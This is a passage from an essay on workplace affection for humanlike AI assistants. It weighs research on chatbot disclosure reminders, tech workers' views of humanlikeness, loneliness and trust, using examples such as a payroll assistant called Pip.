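UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such reminders could distress people who are already isolated. UW-Milwaukee adds that the harm probably depends on the conversation, and that a reminder might do less damage when the subject is less emotional. The paper presents an argument, without an experiment to test it, and according to Michigan State University (2026), the two researchers want others to study how reminders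 affect emotional dependence and how best to word them. Their concern fits the case of the Reddit user who felt worse when an AI character switched to generic crisis messages, but that user was reacting to a change of manner as well as to a warning.

Teaching people how the technology works may not reduce affection either. Freire and colleagues describe students who spent a week in programming workshops about Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Afterwards the students thought Alexa was more intelligent and felt closer to it, and they did not see it as significantly less human. Spending a week making something work may itself make people fonder of it.

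The philosopher Jonathan Birch has suggested regularly prompting users to change a chatbot's personality, so that they notice that someone constructed the personality. This might work with a chatbot that strangers built, but a team that has chosen Pip's jokes could like Pip even more because they chose them.

The payroll clerks already know that Pip is software, but they may not know that their employer stores their chats or that Pip can still open the salary files. Reminding people of those facts would be more useful at work than reminding them that they are talking to software, and researchers could measure whether people then shared less or removed Pip's access.

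### What technology workers make of it

Technology workers might be expected to handle humanlike AI better than most people. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups in which 30 US technology workers discussed it. They included engineers, designers, product managers, policy analysts, writers and communications staff.

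These workers had several competing ideas of what "humanlike" meant. They could describe many possible hazards, but they relied on partial knowledge from their own jobs because they lacked guidance and policy. The researchers, who work at Google, held the groups in October and November 2023, before most offices had AI agents. They asked about opinions, so the study doesn't show whether the workers were better than others at keeping a tool within its limits.

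An employer's rule against "humanlike" AI would mean different things to the engineer who sets up an assistant and the writer who describes it to staff. A specific rule, such as "The assistant must not claim to miss anyone", would be much easier to follow and check.

### The case for leaving affection alone

Fondness for a tool might have benefits that employers could lose by discouraging it. For example, lonely workers may find comfort in an assistant. Singh and colleagues cite two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. Users in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reported less loneliness and better moods, but also excessive use, dependence and withdrawal from other people. Those who confided more in a chatbot companion tended to have lower well-being, although this may be because unhappy people confide more.

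In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people became slightly less lonely after giving up AI assistants. This is better evidence about the average user than about a particular lonely worker, who may not be better off without her assistant. An employer that makes the night shift's assistant less friendly should at least consider whether those workers have anyone else to talk to at that hour.

A humanlike tool might also be easier to work with. Participants in *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) described a "team-like" closeness with an AI agent, and the study found that humanlike cues increased engagement and trust, including trust the agent didn't deserve. But *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found, in an experiment across several cultures, that a more humanlike design made people anthropomorphise AI more without significantly increasing the trust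 they reported or showed in their behaviour.

The second result weakens both the commercial argument that a tool must seem human before people will adopt it and the fear that a humanlike manner will automatically make people trust a tool too much. Neither study shows whether employees use a tool for longer because they like it. Team Agent's friendly manner put some people off, so an employer that wants people to use an assistant could start by asking them what they need it to do.

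The best argument for affection is that it makes people patient while a tool improves. One of Team Agent's users learned early on "not to trust it" and began ignoring it, and so would probably have missed any later improvement. Someone fonder of the agent might have given it another chance. Patience becomes a problem only when people stop reporting mistakes or checking the tool's work. The payroll clerks could forgive Pip for the double booking and still report it, especially if their employer cut the time needed to fill in the form from ten minutes to one.
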